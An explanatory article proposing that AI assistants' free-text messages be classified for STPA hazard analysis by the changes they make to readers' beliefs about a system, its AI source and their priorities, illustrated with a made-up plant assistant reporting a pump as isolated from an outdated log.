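# Classifying AI messages by the beliefs they cause in the people and systems that receive them

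## Hazard analysis and the problem of free-text messages

Classifying AI messages by the beliefs they cause is a proposed way of extending hazard analysis to AI systems that write in ordinary language. In hazard analysis, safety engineers try to work out how a system could kill people or destroy something of value, preferably before anyone builds it. The field has mostly dealt with machines and operators that act through a short list of commands, such as opening a valve or applying the brakes. A language model instead acts by sending text, which may lead a reader to believe something and then do something dangerous because of it. The proposal sorts messages by how they change the reader, who may end up with a wrong estimate of the state of the plant or vehicle they are responsible for, a wrong understanding of the AI, or wrong priorities.

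The scheme combines parts from several literatures and has no founding paper. The best developed part is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out the procedure in a handbook for practising engineers.

Older techniques mostly look for parts that can break, while STPA also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. Thomas (2024) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. During the descent, the landing legs unfolded as planned. Sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration, which was within the design specification, and sent the computer a momentary touchdown signal, as required. The computer then shut down the descent engines, as specified. The lander was still about 40 metres up, and it hit the surface at about 50 miles an hour.

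STPA's advantage over other hazard analysis methods is less certain than its developers' early statements suggest. Leveson and Thomas wrote that in every comparison STPA had found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and many more. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, is more cautious about the comparison with HAZOP, a method common in chemical plants that looks for deviations from normal operation. She finds very few scientific comparisons and sees methodological weaknesses in the published ones. In the study she rates highest, separate expert teams applied the two methods to the same carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The study covered only one plant. However, the classification of messages mainly borrows STPA's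 vocabulary, which is useful whether or not STPA outperforms other methods.

### Losses, hazards and the control loop

An STPA begins by identifying losses, which are anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a leak of sensitive data. The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with a nuclear power plant. Engineers cannot choose the wind, and they may not be able to move the nearby city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard, even on a day when the wind carries the material away from everyone. A risky state is not a hazard if the system has to be in it to serve its purpose. An aircraft in flight could crash, but aircraft are meant to fly, so the analyst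 would list "too close to another aircraft" as a hazard but not "in flight".

Next the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. It is made up of control loops, in which a controller (a person, a program or an organisation) sends control actions down to a controlled process and feedback about the process comes back up. The controller has a process model, which is its set of beliefs about the process and the surroundings. Engineers usually call a person's process model a "mental model", while a "belief" in software may be just the value of a variable. The controller also has a control algorithm, which is the rules, procedures or habits of judgement it uses to choose the next control action based on its beliefs and goals.

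A controller with a faultless algorithm will still do the wrong thing if its process model is wrong. The lander's software followed a sensible rule, which was to cut the engines once on the ground, but it had a false belief that it had landed. Leveson and Thomas list how a process model can come to differ from reality: the controller receives incorrect information, misinterprets or ignores correct information, receives information late or never, or needs information that the designers made no provision for. An AI that reports to a person can contribute to any of these problems.

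Once the control structure exists, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would take an unsafe action or why a safe action would not have its intended effect.

### The aircraft brake controller

The handbook's worked example is the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU), a computer that operates an aircraft's wheel brakes. One of its functions, Autobrake, applies the brakes automatically on landing or when the crew abandon a takeoff. The example covers one control action, the Brake command.

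An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas write each one in five parts. Their example "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during a normal takeoff" contains the first four, which are the source (BSCU Autobrake), the type (provides), the control action (Brake command) and the context (during a normal takeoff). The fifth is a reference to the hazard, in this case deceleration after V1, the speed beyond which the crew are committed to taking off. The context is the most important part because nobody would design in a command that was always dangerous, so the analyst has to specify when this one is.

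The type comes from a list of four, which also form the columns of the table that the analyst fills in.

| Type of unsafe control action | Autobrake example |
|---|---|
| Not providing the action leads to a hazard | No Brake command during the landing roll, although the crew had armed the unit |
| Providing the action leads to a hazard | Brake command during a normal takeoff; too little braking in the landing roll; braking that pulls the aircraft to one side |
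| Too early, too late or out of order | Brake command arrives too many seconds after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. Each entry in the table can be restated as a constraint on the controller, such as "Autobrake must not command braking during a normal takeoff." The method is meant to be simple. The brake controller needs one row, and the flight crew, who can arm the unit, switch it off or brake by hand, need a few more. An analyst can fill in every cell, and a colleague can check that none is empty.

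### A plant assistant and a pump

Now consider a made-up chemical plant with a pump whose tag number is P-101. Before fitters open the pump's casing, somebody has to isolate it, which means closing the valves on either side, draining it and locking off the motor's electrical supply. The loss to prevent is injury. The hazard is a casing opened while the pump is live, that is, under pressure or able to start. (Since Leveson and Thomas advise against naming single components in a system-level hazard, an analysis of the whole plant would probably list something like "people exposed to live equipment" and place the open casing beneath it as a sub-hazard.)

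The staff have an AI assistant, a language model on their tablets with access to the plant's records. A fitter asks whether she can start work, and the assistant replies, "P-101 is isolated." It takes this from a log of isolation orders and has no input from sensors on the breaker or the valves. A log entry shows that a supervisor ordered the isolation, and the electrician has usually carried out the order by the time anyone asks. Some days he has been called to another job before doing it. Once in a while he has locked off P-102 by mistake, or someone has restored the power for a test run without updating the log. In all these cases the assistant's reply matches the log, but the pump is not isolated.

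This kind of problem is much older than AI. Leveson and Thomas mention that many workplace accidents happen because people believe energy is off when it is on, which lockout and tagout procedures exist to prevent. They also describe a death at an aircraft's bomb bay door. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close while a mechanical interlock was holding it open for maintenance. When the maintenance worker released the interlock several hours later, the earlier command took effect and the door closed.

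An order is poor evidence that anything has happened. The handbook lists assuming that earlier commands succeeded as a common flaw in control algorithms, and the flaw matters most where no feedback shows the result. For example, autobrake might fail to brake because it assumes that it is already braking. People also issue a command and then, without noticing, update their mental model as if the command had worked. The plant assistant passes that assumption on to somebody who did not issue the order and may not know that the order is the only evidence.

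### Command, feedback or other information

To place the assistant's message in the control structure, the analyst has to decide whether it is a control action, feedback or other information, which are the categories Leveson and Thomas allow. A message can influence its recipient without being a control action. A high-temperature signal may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the signal is still feedback. Pilots who declare an emergency oblige air traffic control to respond, but they do not control it. For Leveson and Thomas, control involves purposeful decisions in pursuit of a goal, and it usually goes with authority and some supervision of whatever is lower in the structure. Control does not require obedience, so an instruction from the ground is a control action even though pilots can disregard it when safety demands.

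By that test, "P-101 is isolated" looks like feedback, because it reports a state, the fitter decides what to do about it, and the assistant has no authority over her. If the two worked as peers, each with its own tasks and neither supervising the other, the analyst might call it other information. But if site rules said that nobody could open a casing until the assistant released the job, the same message would be close to a command. A real example from aviation is TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Leveson and Thomas note in a footnote that TCAS in some respects controls the pilots, because they must follow its resolution advisories. The pilots can also enter settings that affect how it generates the advisories. Leveson and Thomas expect more of these "partnerships" as automation spreads.

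The choice of label has little effect on which accidents the analysis finds. An analyst who mistakenly marks a control action as feedback will miss it in the search for unsafe control actions, but will find the same accident in the scenario step, which covers missing or delayed feedback. The scenario step also covers incorrect feedback, which is the problem in the pump example. An analyst who calls the message a control action records that the assistant reports P-101 isolated while it is live. An analyst who calls it feedback starts from the fitter's unsafe action, opening a live pump, asks why a competent person would do that, and finds that she believed the assistant's report.

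Leveson and Thomas claim only that such mistakes usually have no significant effect, and they seem right to say "usually". An unsafe control action turns directly into a constraint on the controller it names, so if it names the fitter instead of the assistant, an analyst in a hurry may constrain only the fitter and recommend more training. This is a reason to treat an AI's messages as control actions even where it has little authority. The assistant's replies are at least purposeful in a modest sense, since its designers gave it the job of helping staff decide what to do next.

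### Where free text breaks the method

So the assistant gets a table of its own, and the difficulty is what to put in the rows.

A hazard analysis table cannot have a row for every possible message. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, the rest are still far too many to list. Most of the rows would also be redundant. "P-101 is isolated", "101 is locked off" and "you're fine to open that pump" would each need an entry, although they mean much the same thing to the fitter at the pump.

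The alternative is a single row, "send message", with the text as a parameter. The four types still cover every harmful case, since the assistant either fails to send a warning, sends something it should not have, or sends it at the wrong moment. (The type concerned with duration does not apply because a message is a discrete event. The handbook treats the crew's command to power off the BSCU the same way.) But the types become less useful, because almost everything that can be wrong with a message's content falls in one cell, "providing leads to a hazard", and the analyst needs help searching that cell.

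In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to consider whether a control action's parameter could be insufficient, excessive or in the wrong direction for the context. This works very well for the brakes, where the controller commands an amount of braking. Too little fails to stop the aircraft, and uneven braking turns it. A few questions cover infinitely many brake settings because the settings lie along a scale and the danger changes in an orderly way along it.

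A sentence has no such magnitude. "P-101 is isolated" is neither more nor less than "P-102 is isolated". They differ by one character, but on a given morning one may be true and the other false, and believing the false one could be fatal. Two messages with no words in common can also have the same effect. Similar wording is therefore almost no evidence that two messages are similarly dangerous.

An analyst can still classify some free-text messages this way. "Wait ten minutes for it to drain" contains a number, which can be too low. "Probably isolated" is weaker than "isolated", so a message can be too strong. Saying that the pump is live when it is isolated might count as a wrong direction. But these scales measure the draining time or how firmly the reader ends up believing something, so an analyst who applies them has switched, without saying so, from examining the words to examining the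 pump and the reader.

That is a good move, and the handbook has a precedent for it. When a control structure threatens to become unmanageable, Leveson and Thomas recommend abstraction, which means beginning with a broad action such as a climb manoeuvre and leaving the individual buttons, switches and levers for later. A climb manoeuvre groups many hand movements by their effect on the aircraft. Leveson and Thomas also warn against vague labels on the arrows, such as "Command" or "Status", and want labels that give the type of information sent. "Chat message" would be one of these vague labels. Messages could instead be grouped by their effect on the person who reads them, and if the analyst tracks only a few things about that person, there may be few enough groups to count. To group messages this way, the analyst needs an account of what a message can change in the reader.

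### What a human recipient's model contains

In an appendix on human and automated controllers, Leveson and Thomas divide a human controller's beliefs into four mental models: of the controlled process, the automation, the environment and other controllers. The fitter has beliefs about the pump, the assistant, conditions in the pump house and what the electrician has done. The model of the automation is easy to overlook. According to the handbook, people who supervise automation need a basic understanding of how it works, and confusion about this can itself lead to losses. If the fitter wrongly believes that the assistant reads a sensor on the breaker, she will trust its report more than she should, even when the report is true.

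A belief about any of these things may concern its present state or how it behaves. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to consider both, along with beliefs about past states and predictions of future ones. In Leveson's account, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, involved errors about both state and behavior. Operators restarting a reactor thought it was starting up too slowly, so they added heat when it was already too hot. No display showed how fast the temperature was rising, and better instruments might have corrected this mistake about the reactor's state. But the operators and the plant's designers also believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, and hence that a runaway reaction was impossible. Better instruments would have done little to correct that belief. It had once been well founded, because tests had shown the original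 catalyst to be nonreactive, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests.

Listing beliefs does not explain why someone acts on them. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) proposed an extension of STPA for people who work with automation, meant to show why an unsafe act can seem appropriate to the person at the time. They demonstrated it on the pilots' control of pitch in the Air France 447 accident. According to the handbook, a speed probe iced over, the autopilot shut itself off, and the flight control system kept working in a mode without stall protection. A pilot who missed the change of mode would have had a wrong model of the automation, whatever he believed about the aircraft's altitude. In her MIT thesis, *Engineering for humans*, France applied the same approach to four versions of an automated parking system with different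 levels of automation, to compare how the designs would affect safety through the driver's behaviour.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, gives a more general model that covers both people and machines. In this model, a controller has responsibilities, a decision-making part (the control algorithm), a process model, a current state or mode, various inputs, and an interpretation step in which inputs update the process model. Thomas examines updates to beliefs in the same way the handbook examines commands. A controller may fail to update a belief when it should, update it wrongly because of an input, update it too early or too late, or stop updating it too soon or continue too long. These are the four types of unsafe control action, applied to what happens inside the controller. For example, if someone restores power to P-101 at noon and the fitter still believes what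 she read at eight, her belief has failed to update. She may also have started the day with a default belief, before any message reached her, that any pump on the job list is safe to open.

Including the recipient's belief in the analysis helps considerably with free-text messages, because the belief links the message to the action. The message is an input that changes the belief, and the recipient then acts on that belief by opening the casing. The analyst can ask the usual questions about the belief without needing a scale for the sentence.

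Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, adapts Thomas's model to people, keeping the responsibilities and changing three other parts. The process model becomes a mental model, which experience and training keep changing. Interpretation becomes information processing, because people can attend to only part of what reaches them. A busy nurse, for example, may not take in an alarm. Finally, the current goal replaces the current state. A vending machine dispenses the item a customer selects if it is in its "paid" state and does nothing if it is in its "unpaid" state. Harrington argues that people have no comparable states worth modelling, apart from being conscious or unconscious. Their response to the same information varies with their goals. A clinician who wants to cut costs may choose a different treatment from one who wants to stay on good terms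 with a drug company, even though both have heard the same things from the patient.

This goes too far as a claim about people. Harrington's own scenarios allow for controllers who are stressed or fatigued, and Leveson and Thomas note that some cars already try to detect whether the driver is intoxicated or inattentive, which are states in any ordinary sense. Still, the model needs a place for priorities, and the current goal provides one. Suppose the assistant adds that the unit has to be running again by noon. That may be true, and it doesn't change what the fitter believes about the pump or the assistant, but it may still lead her to open the casing before she has tried the breaker.

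Together, these models cover the three things that the proposed classification tracks. Beliefs about the controlled process and the environment make up the reader's estimate of the system's state. When the automation is an AI, the model of the automation is the reader's picture of that AI. Harrington's current goal corresponds to priorities. The model of other controllers doesn't clearly belong to any of the three, but an analyst would probably count what the electrician has or has not done as part of the system's state. This category fits imperfectly, and it would fit less well in a plant where several people and several AI systems all report to one another.

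In one of Harrington's scenarios, which describes P-101 almost exactly, a person has a mental model in which an input directly indicates the system's status, when it really measures something else that may not always agree with that status. The isolation log is such an input, but the fitter never sees it. She sees the assistant's sentence, which is worded like a gauge reading. If the assistant had written that the log shows an isolation order for P-101 at 07:40, she would have formed a different belief from the same record, and quite possibly had a reason to go and try the breaker.

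## Grouping messages by the change they make in a recipient's beliefs

Suppose the fitter does not know whether pump P-101 is isolated or where the assistant gets its information, and plans to check everything before she opens the casing. "P-101 is isolated" and "101 is locked off" would change only her belief about the pump, and in the same way, so they count as one message. A reply that cited the log would also change her belief about the source, so it belongs in a different group.

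To state this exactly, the analyst chooses a few variables to track in the reader and lists the values each one can take. A recipient state is one value for every variable. The update function, written U, takes a recipient's state s and a message m and gives the state she is in after reading it:

U(s, m) = s′

Two messages m and n are in the same class for a recipient in state s if U(s, m) = U(s, n), meaning that both messages lead to the same next state. Each message leads to exactly one next state from s, so it belongs to exactly one class, whatever its length and wording.

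The update function U assumes that a person in a given state always responds to a given message in the same way. But a fitter might take a sentence at face value on Monday and question it on Tuesday because she is tired. If the analyst does not track tiredness, the same state and message have produced two results, and no update function fits. The analyst can add tiredness to the variables, or let U return a probability for each next state. Using probabilities makes classes much harder to count, because two messages would have to match in all their probabilities to belong to the same class.

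For the pump, three variables are enough to show how the method works.

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What she believes about the pump | isolated, live, unknown |
| What she believes about the assistant's source | live reading, old log, unknown |
| Her priority | verify first, restart first |

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 recipient states. The fitter starts in (unknown, unknown, verify first), and the message "P-101 is isolated" moves her to (isolated, unknown, verify first).

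### Same state, same action or same hazard

Requiring two messages to lead to the same state is a strict test. An analyst may care only about what the reader does next, which depends on the reader's control algorithm as well as her state. Suppose the fitter opens the casing at once if she believes the pump is isolated and either thinks the assistant has a live reading or is herself putting the restart first. In every other state, she tries the breaker before touching anything. Under this made-up rule, 4 of the 18 states lead her to open the casing without trying the breaker first.

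Suppose a fitter is in a hurry and knows nothing about the assistant's source. "P-101 is isolated" and "The breaker sensor shows that P-101 is isolated" leave her in different belief states, because the second also changes what she believes about the source. She opens the casing after either message, so grouping by action would put the two together even though grouping by belief state separates them.

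A still looser test groups messages only by whether a hazard follows, which depends on the real pump as well as on the reader. If P-101 is live, opening the casing is hazardous and trying the breaker is not, so grouping by hazard gives the same two groups as grouping by action. If P-101 is isolated, she can safely do either, so every message falls into one group, including a false "P-101 is live". The two tests differ more when she has more options. She might phone the electrician, fetch a supervisor or start another job, and the hazard test groups the messages that lead to these actions together because none of the actions involves opening a live pump.

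Messages that lead to the same state also lead to the same action, and in the same plant conditions the same action carries the same hazard. So each looser test merges groups that the stricter one separates. The hazard test is the closest to STPA, but it discards most of the information an engineer would need to fix the problem. A fitter who trusts a sensor that doesn't exist needs a different remedy from one who knows about the log and is rushing.

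### Counting the classes

If the reader's starting state is known, messages fall into at most 18 classes, because the reader can end up in only 18 states. But the assistant usually doesn't know the reader's state, and readers differ in what they already believe. The analyst may therefore want to group two messages together only if they lead to the same final state from every starting state. Each class then corresponds to a list of final states, one for each of the 18 starting states, with 18 possibilities for each entry.

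| What two messages must share | Most classes from one known start | Most classes if the effect must match from every start |
|---|---|---|
| Resulting state | 18 | 18^18, about 3.9 × 10^22 |
| Resulting action (open, or check first) | 2 | 2^18 = 262,144 |

The action count of 3.9 × 10^22 is far smaller than the 10^80 strings of twenty words, but it is still too large for anyone to fill in a table by hand.

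These are upper limits, though, and most of the lists they include describe no message anybody would write. Many ordinary messages set some of the variables and leave the others alone. Such a message can do four things to the fitter's belief about the pump (set it to one of three values, or leave it), four to her belief about the source and three to her priority, which makes 48 classes. People also discount reports from sources they distrust. If the effect on her belief about the pump can depend on what she thinks the source is, there are 4^3 = 64 possible effects on that belief, and 64 × 4 × 3 = 768 classes. The count therefore depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about readers.

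Instead of listing whole classes, the analyst can mark which of the 18 × 18 = 324 pairs of starting and resulting states are dangerous. A message is unsafe for an unknown reader if it produces a dangerous pair in anyone who might read it. Checking 324 pairs is tedious but feasible, and the pairs the analyst can't classify are at least visible.

Sometimes a message's effect on one reader determines its effect on all the others. Veltman (1996), in *Defaults in Update Semantics*, worked out when this happens. In update semantics, the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to the information state of anyone who accepts it, much like an update function. An information state is the set of possibilities that a person has not ruled out. If the only question is whether P-101 is isolated or live, there are four information states: the person has ruled out neither possibility, only "isolated",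 only "live", or both. Veltman calls the state with both ruled out the absurd state. The other three match the values of the pump variable.

Plain statements of fact rule out possibilities. Veltman calls a system "additive" if a sentence always adds to a person's knowledge exactly the information it would give someone who knew nothing. In an additive system, an analyst can work out a message's effect on every reader from its effect on a reader who knows nothing, so there can't be more classes of message than states. For the four states above, this lowers the limit from 4^4 = 256 to 4.

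An analyst who tests messages only on ignorant readers will misclassify some that contain "might". On Veltman's account, "P-101 might be live" gives no new information about the pump, and the reader only checks the sentence against what she already believes. If she has not ruled out that the pump is live, she accepts the sentence and her beliefs stay the same. If she has ruled it out, she cannot accept the sentence. An ignorant reader's beliefs about the pump therefore stay the same, as they would after reading "The canteen closes at two", so the analyst would put both messages in one class. But the message about the pump is a warning that could save the life of a fitter who wrongly believes that the pump is isolated.

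The rules in Veltman's system show that the warning conflicts with this fitter's beliefs, but not how she would revise them. Presumably a sensible fitter would go and look. The rules also cover only how people ought to respond, given what the words mean, and real readers may respond differently. In any case, a cautious assistant will write many sentences containing "might", so the analyst should not rely on the additive shortcut.

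### Merging messages that lead to the same action

Economists often represent a message by the action it causes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who decides in advance how to reveal information and a receiver who knows this decision. In the main example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and she will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who always wants a conviction designs the investigation and must report its result honestly. His best design reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of the "guilty" reports are then correct, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

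The prosecutor needs only two reports, one for each action the judge can take. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, a scheme needs no more messages than the receiver has actions. In any scheme, an analyst can replace all the messages that lead the receiver to take a certain action with a single recommendation to take it. The action was her best response to each of those messages, so it is still her best response when she knows only that one of them was sent. Doing this for every action leaves at most one message per action, and the receiver behaves exactly as before. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) uses the same step.

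The reduction saves less when the receiver has more possible actions. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies it by recording, after each signal, the action that the signal leads the receiver to take. But an action in its model is a set of n yes-or-no guesses, so there are 2^n possible actions. Twenty guesses give more than a million possible recommendations. The fitter's case is unusually easy because there are only two actions, opening the casing and trying the breaker.

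Kamenica and Gentzkow's result also depends on the receiver updating her beliefs perfectly and then taking the best available action. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) relaxes the second requirement by letting her take any action that is nearly as good as the best one. The reduction then fails, even with two actions and three possible states of the world. In the paper's example, a sender restricted to recommending single actions does at most half as well as it could with other messages. A message must now stand for the set of all actions that might follow it, and the number of these sets grows exponentially with the number of actions, reaching 1,023 for ten actions. Yang and Zhang show that far fewer can occur when the world has few possible states.

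For the pump, this adds only one group, the messages after which the fitter might either open the casing or check. A hazard analyst can assume the worst and count these with the messages that lead the fitter to open it, which brings the number of groups back to two.

Messages in natural language are also hard to group because their meaning is less definite. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) deals with messages such as reference letters, which often carry implicit or redundant information and can be interpreted in several ways. It therefore drops the one-to-one match between signals and recommended actions, and lets a signal lead to a probability distribution over actions. With two actions, one number between 0 and 1 describes that distribution, so there are infinitely many groups unless an analyst divides the range into bands. For example, the analyst might separate messages that lead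 to an unchecked opening more than once in a thousand readings from the rest. The theory doesn't supply that threshold, so the analyst has to choose it on safety grounds.

The best evidence that the groups might be few in practice comes from a simulation of a school bully. In *Minimal Mental Models*, Pynadath and Marsella (2007) had the bully decide whether to pick on another pupil by predicting how the teacher would respond. His model of the teacher had three weights, adding up to 1, for how much she cared about him, his victim and an onlooker. This allowed infinitely many models, so Pynadath and Marsella first restricted the weights to steps of 0.1, which left 66.

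They then merged any models of the teacher that predicted the same behavior. Each of the 66 types of bully they simulated needed only four or five of the original models. When they also merged models that a bully could confuse without losing any expected utility, each type needed between two and four. When they allowed a 10% loss, seven types needed only one model, which means they didn't need to model the teacher at all. One type still needed four models when they allowed a 25% loss.

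These tests are close to grouping by action and grouping by hazard, except that Pynadath and Marsella grouped beliefs about a person rather than messages. To apply the method to messages, an analyst would group two messages together whenever the beliefs they produced fell into the same group. The simulation also suggests that the largest counts in the table may overstate the work required. The teacher could choose from 2,401 policies, each specifying her response to every combination of actions by the bully and onlooker. Across 4,356 pairings of bully and teacher, she used only eight of these policies. Most of the others made no sense, such as punishing the bully only when he behaved well.

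I would not lean on these numbers very heavily, however.<br>

The scenario was tiny, and its designers had written every character's preferences themselves. Pynadath and Marsella point out that the figures are specific to their example. The starting figure of 66 came from the step size, and steps of 0.01 would have given 5,151. Pynadath and Marsella also measured average losses, but a hazard analyst would have to use worst-case losses, because an average within a 10% tolerance could still include a rare death. They say this change is easy to make.

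### When another message follows

So far the reader has acted after a single message. In a conversation, two readers who would act the same way after one message can act differently after the next. Suppose two fitters are in a hurry and convinced that P-101 is isolated. One thinks the assistant has a live reading, and the other thinks it relies on an old log. Both would open the casing, so grouping by action puts them together. Then the assistant adds, "The log is out of date." The fitter who thinks it has a live reading ignores this and opens the casing. The other no longer knows whether the pump is isolated and goes to try the breaker.

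If an analyst had merged the two fitters' states, the new message would have two different results from the same state, so the analyst could not say what it does. The same problem arises if the analyst tracks only beliefs about the pump and leaves out the source. A grouping is safe to use in a conversation only if no later message can split a group.

Automata theory has a standard treatment of this problem. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it at the end. Two strings are equivalent if no continuation would make the machine accept one and reject the other. A finite automaton can recognise a set of strings if and only if this relation produces finitely many classes (the Myhill–Nerode theorem). The number of classes is also the number of states in the smallest automaton that recognises the set. For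 example, a machine that checks whether binary numbers are divisible by three needs only three states, one for each possible remainder of the digits read so far.

In the pump example, each symbol is a message, each string is a conversation, and a string is accepted if the fitter opens the casing without checking. Two conversations are equivalent if adding the same messages to both would always lead her to the same choice. The analyst can find the groups by starting with the two action groups and splitting a group whenever adding the same message to two of its conversations would put them in different groups.

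How finely the states are split depends on which messages are available. Suppose each message sets one variable. Using the fitter's rule from earlier, the analyst gets 8 groups (2 × 2 × 2) instead of 18 states, because believing that the pump is live always leads to the same behavior as not knowing, and believing that the assistant uses the old log always leads to the same behavior as not knowing its source. Now add the message "The log is out of date", and suppose it makes the fitter unsure about the pump if she thinks the assistant uses the log, but has no effect otherwise. The analyst must then separate believing in the old log from not knowing the source, which raises the count to 12 groups (2 × 3 × 2).

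The count that requires the same effect from every starting state also has a counterpart, the syntactic monoid. Its members are classes of strings that are interchangeable whatever comes before or after them. Each class corresponds to one way a string can move the smallest automaton between its states. An automaton with four states allows 4^4 = 256 such ways, but only 15 occur in one standard example. These classes are useful for analyzing conversations because the classes of the individual messages, taken in order, determine the class of the whole sequence.

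Fairly little of the theorem carries over exactly. If the tracked variables and the message together determine the next state, there cannot be more classes of conversation than states, and the splitting procedure finds the smallest set of states that works. (The theorem normally assumes a finite alphabet, and there are infinitely many possible messages if nobody limits their length, but this part of the argument doesn't need a finite alphabet.) However, the theorem starts from a precise set of accepted strings, and nobody has a list of all the conversations after which a fitter opens a pump. The theorem therefore shows what follows if real readers have finitely many relevant states, but provides no evidence that they do.

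Researchers who study belief revision ran into a similar problem. Their original model took a set of beliefs and a new sentence and returned a new set of beliefs. *Preferred History Semantics for Iterated Updates* gives an example of what this model leaves out, and the example is easy to adapt to the plant. One fitter hears that the valves are shut and then that the motor is locked off. Another hears the same reports in the opposite order. Both now believe both reports. Then they learn that one of the two jobs has not been done, but not which one. They may drop different beliefs, even though they held the same ones before.

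Strength of belief can have this effect too. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* considers somebody who believes two things, one more firmly than the other, and attributes the problem to the assumption that revision depends only on the set of beliefs. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) explains that this assumption requires people with the same beliefs to have the same beliefs after equivalent news. Darwiche and Pearl, who proposed an influential alternative in 1997, required this only of people in the same epistemic state, which includes more than their current beliefs. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) notes that they never gave a standard definition of an epistemic state. They required only that each one have an associated set of beliefs.

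The analyst still has to decide what else to include, and the obvious additions greatly increase the number of cases. Two yes-or-no facts give four possible situations and allow 15 consistent sets of beliefs. If the analyst also tracks how plausible the reader finds each situation relative to the others, there are 75 possible rankings, counting ties. With three facts, there are 255 sets of beliefs and 545,835 rankings. Even a complete ranking may not be enough, because *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis et al., 2019) shows that Darwiche and Pearl's rules permit ways of revising beliefs that no such ranking can capture.

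### Where the finite count comes from

The pump example has 18 states because the analyst chose three variables and gave each two or three values. Theorists who make different choices get different numbers of states. *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (2022), for instance, assumes that infinitely many epistemic states lie behind every set of beliefs. So the classification makes free text tractable only in the sense that an analyst can always decide to track a small number of things. Finding out whether those are the right things to track requires studying the plant and its staff.

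Each extra yes-or-no variable also doubles the number of states, so ten more would turn 18 states into 18,432. An analyst will therefore leave out many variables. The hazards give some help in choosing which to keep, since a belief is worth tracking if it could change whether somebody opens a live pump. One candidate is what the fitter thinks other people know. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention an auction bidder who holds the same beliefs about the item but bids differently depending on how well informed she thinks her rivals are. Similarly, a fitter might skip her own check if she thinks the electrician has read the same message and would have objected.

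A message can be dangerous even if it changes none of the variables that the analyst tracks. Suppose the assistant says that the casing contains only water when it contains acid. None of the three variables changes, so the message falls into the "no change in the tracked variables" class with the one about the canteen, but it may lead the fitter to leave her face shield in the van. The analyst should therefore check examples from this class, as from any other, for dangers that the variables don't capture.

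Some messages have no clear effect to record. Veltman gives the example of "He is just joking", said to somebody who can't tell who "he" is. A similar message in the plant would be "It's isolated", sent to a fitter who has just asked about two pumps. She may assume it means the wrong pump, ask again or ignore the reply, so the update function has no single value to return.

The analyst therefore needs a residual class for messages whose effect is undefined or unknown, including any that affect the reader other than through her beliefs and priorities. This class gives every possible message a place in the scheme, but that doesn't show that the scheme is useful, because a scheme with no variables and one residual class would also cover every message. The analyst should treat residual messages as unsafe until somebody has examined them, and should count them. If a large share of the assistant's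 real messages fall into this class, the variables need changing.

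## Writing unsafe control actions for classes of messages

A message class is useful in an STPA only if an analyst can write it into the table of unsafe control actions. The obvious first entry, "The assistant makes the fitter believe that P-101 is isolated," seems to break both of Leveson and Thomas's rules about the context. The context is the part of the entry that states when the action is dangerous.

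One rule is that the context must be a condition that is actually true, not something the controller believes. An analyst should write "Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" rather than "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing." The wrong belief is only one possible cause of the braking, and the analyst looks for causes later, in the scenario step. The second entry would also lead to a constraint that Autobrake can't meet, because it would have to avoid braking whenever it was mistaken about landing, and it can't detect when it is mistaken.

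The other rule is not to replace the context with an outcome. "Autobrake provides Brake command resulting in a collision" leaves out when braking is dangerous, so engineers have no condition to write into a requirement.

A belief that a message causes is both a belief and an outcome. The attempt above also has no context, so the constraint derived from it would forbid the assistant from ever letting the fitter believe that the pump is isolated, even when it is isolated and she needs to start work.

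### Two ways to repair the entry

Both rules are about the context, so the analyst can put the belief in the name of the control action instead. The entry becomes "The assistant tells the fitter that P-101 is isolated while P-101 is live", and its context is an actual condition of the pump. Leveson and Thomas ask for names of this kind. They prefer "BSCU power on/off" to "BSCU button" or "Encoded digital packets", because what carries the information doesn't matter at this stage. The wording of a message also only carries information, so the name can leave it out.

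"Tells" needs a definition, though, because people draw conclusions that a message doesn't state. If the fitter asks whether she can start and the assistant replies, "Your spanners are in the van", she will probably conclude that the pump is isolated. The class must therefore include every message that would leave her believing that the pump is isolated.

The words "once she had read it" let an analyst count a warning that she never reads. Suppose the assistant warns her that the pump is live, but she never looks at her tablet. If only messages that worked counted, the analyst would have to record that the assistant gave no warning. Counting the warning as given is simpler, and the analyst can then ask in the scenario step why it had no effect, as they would for a brake command that the brakes failed to carry out.

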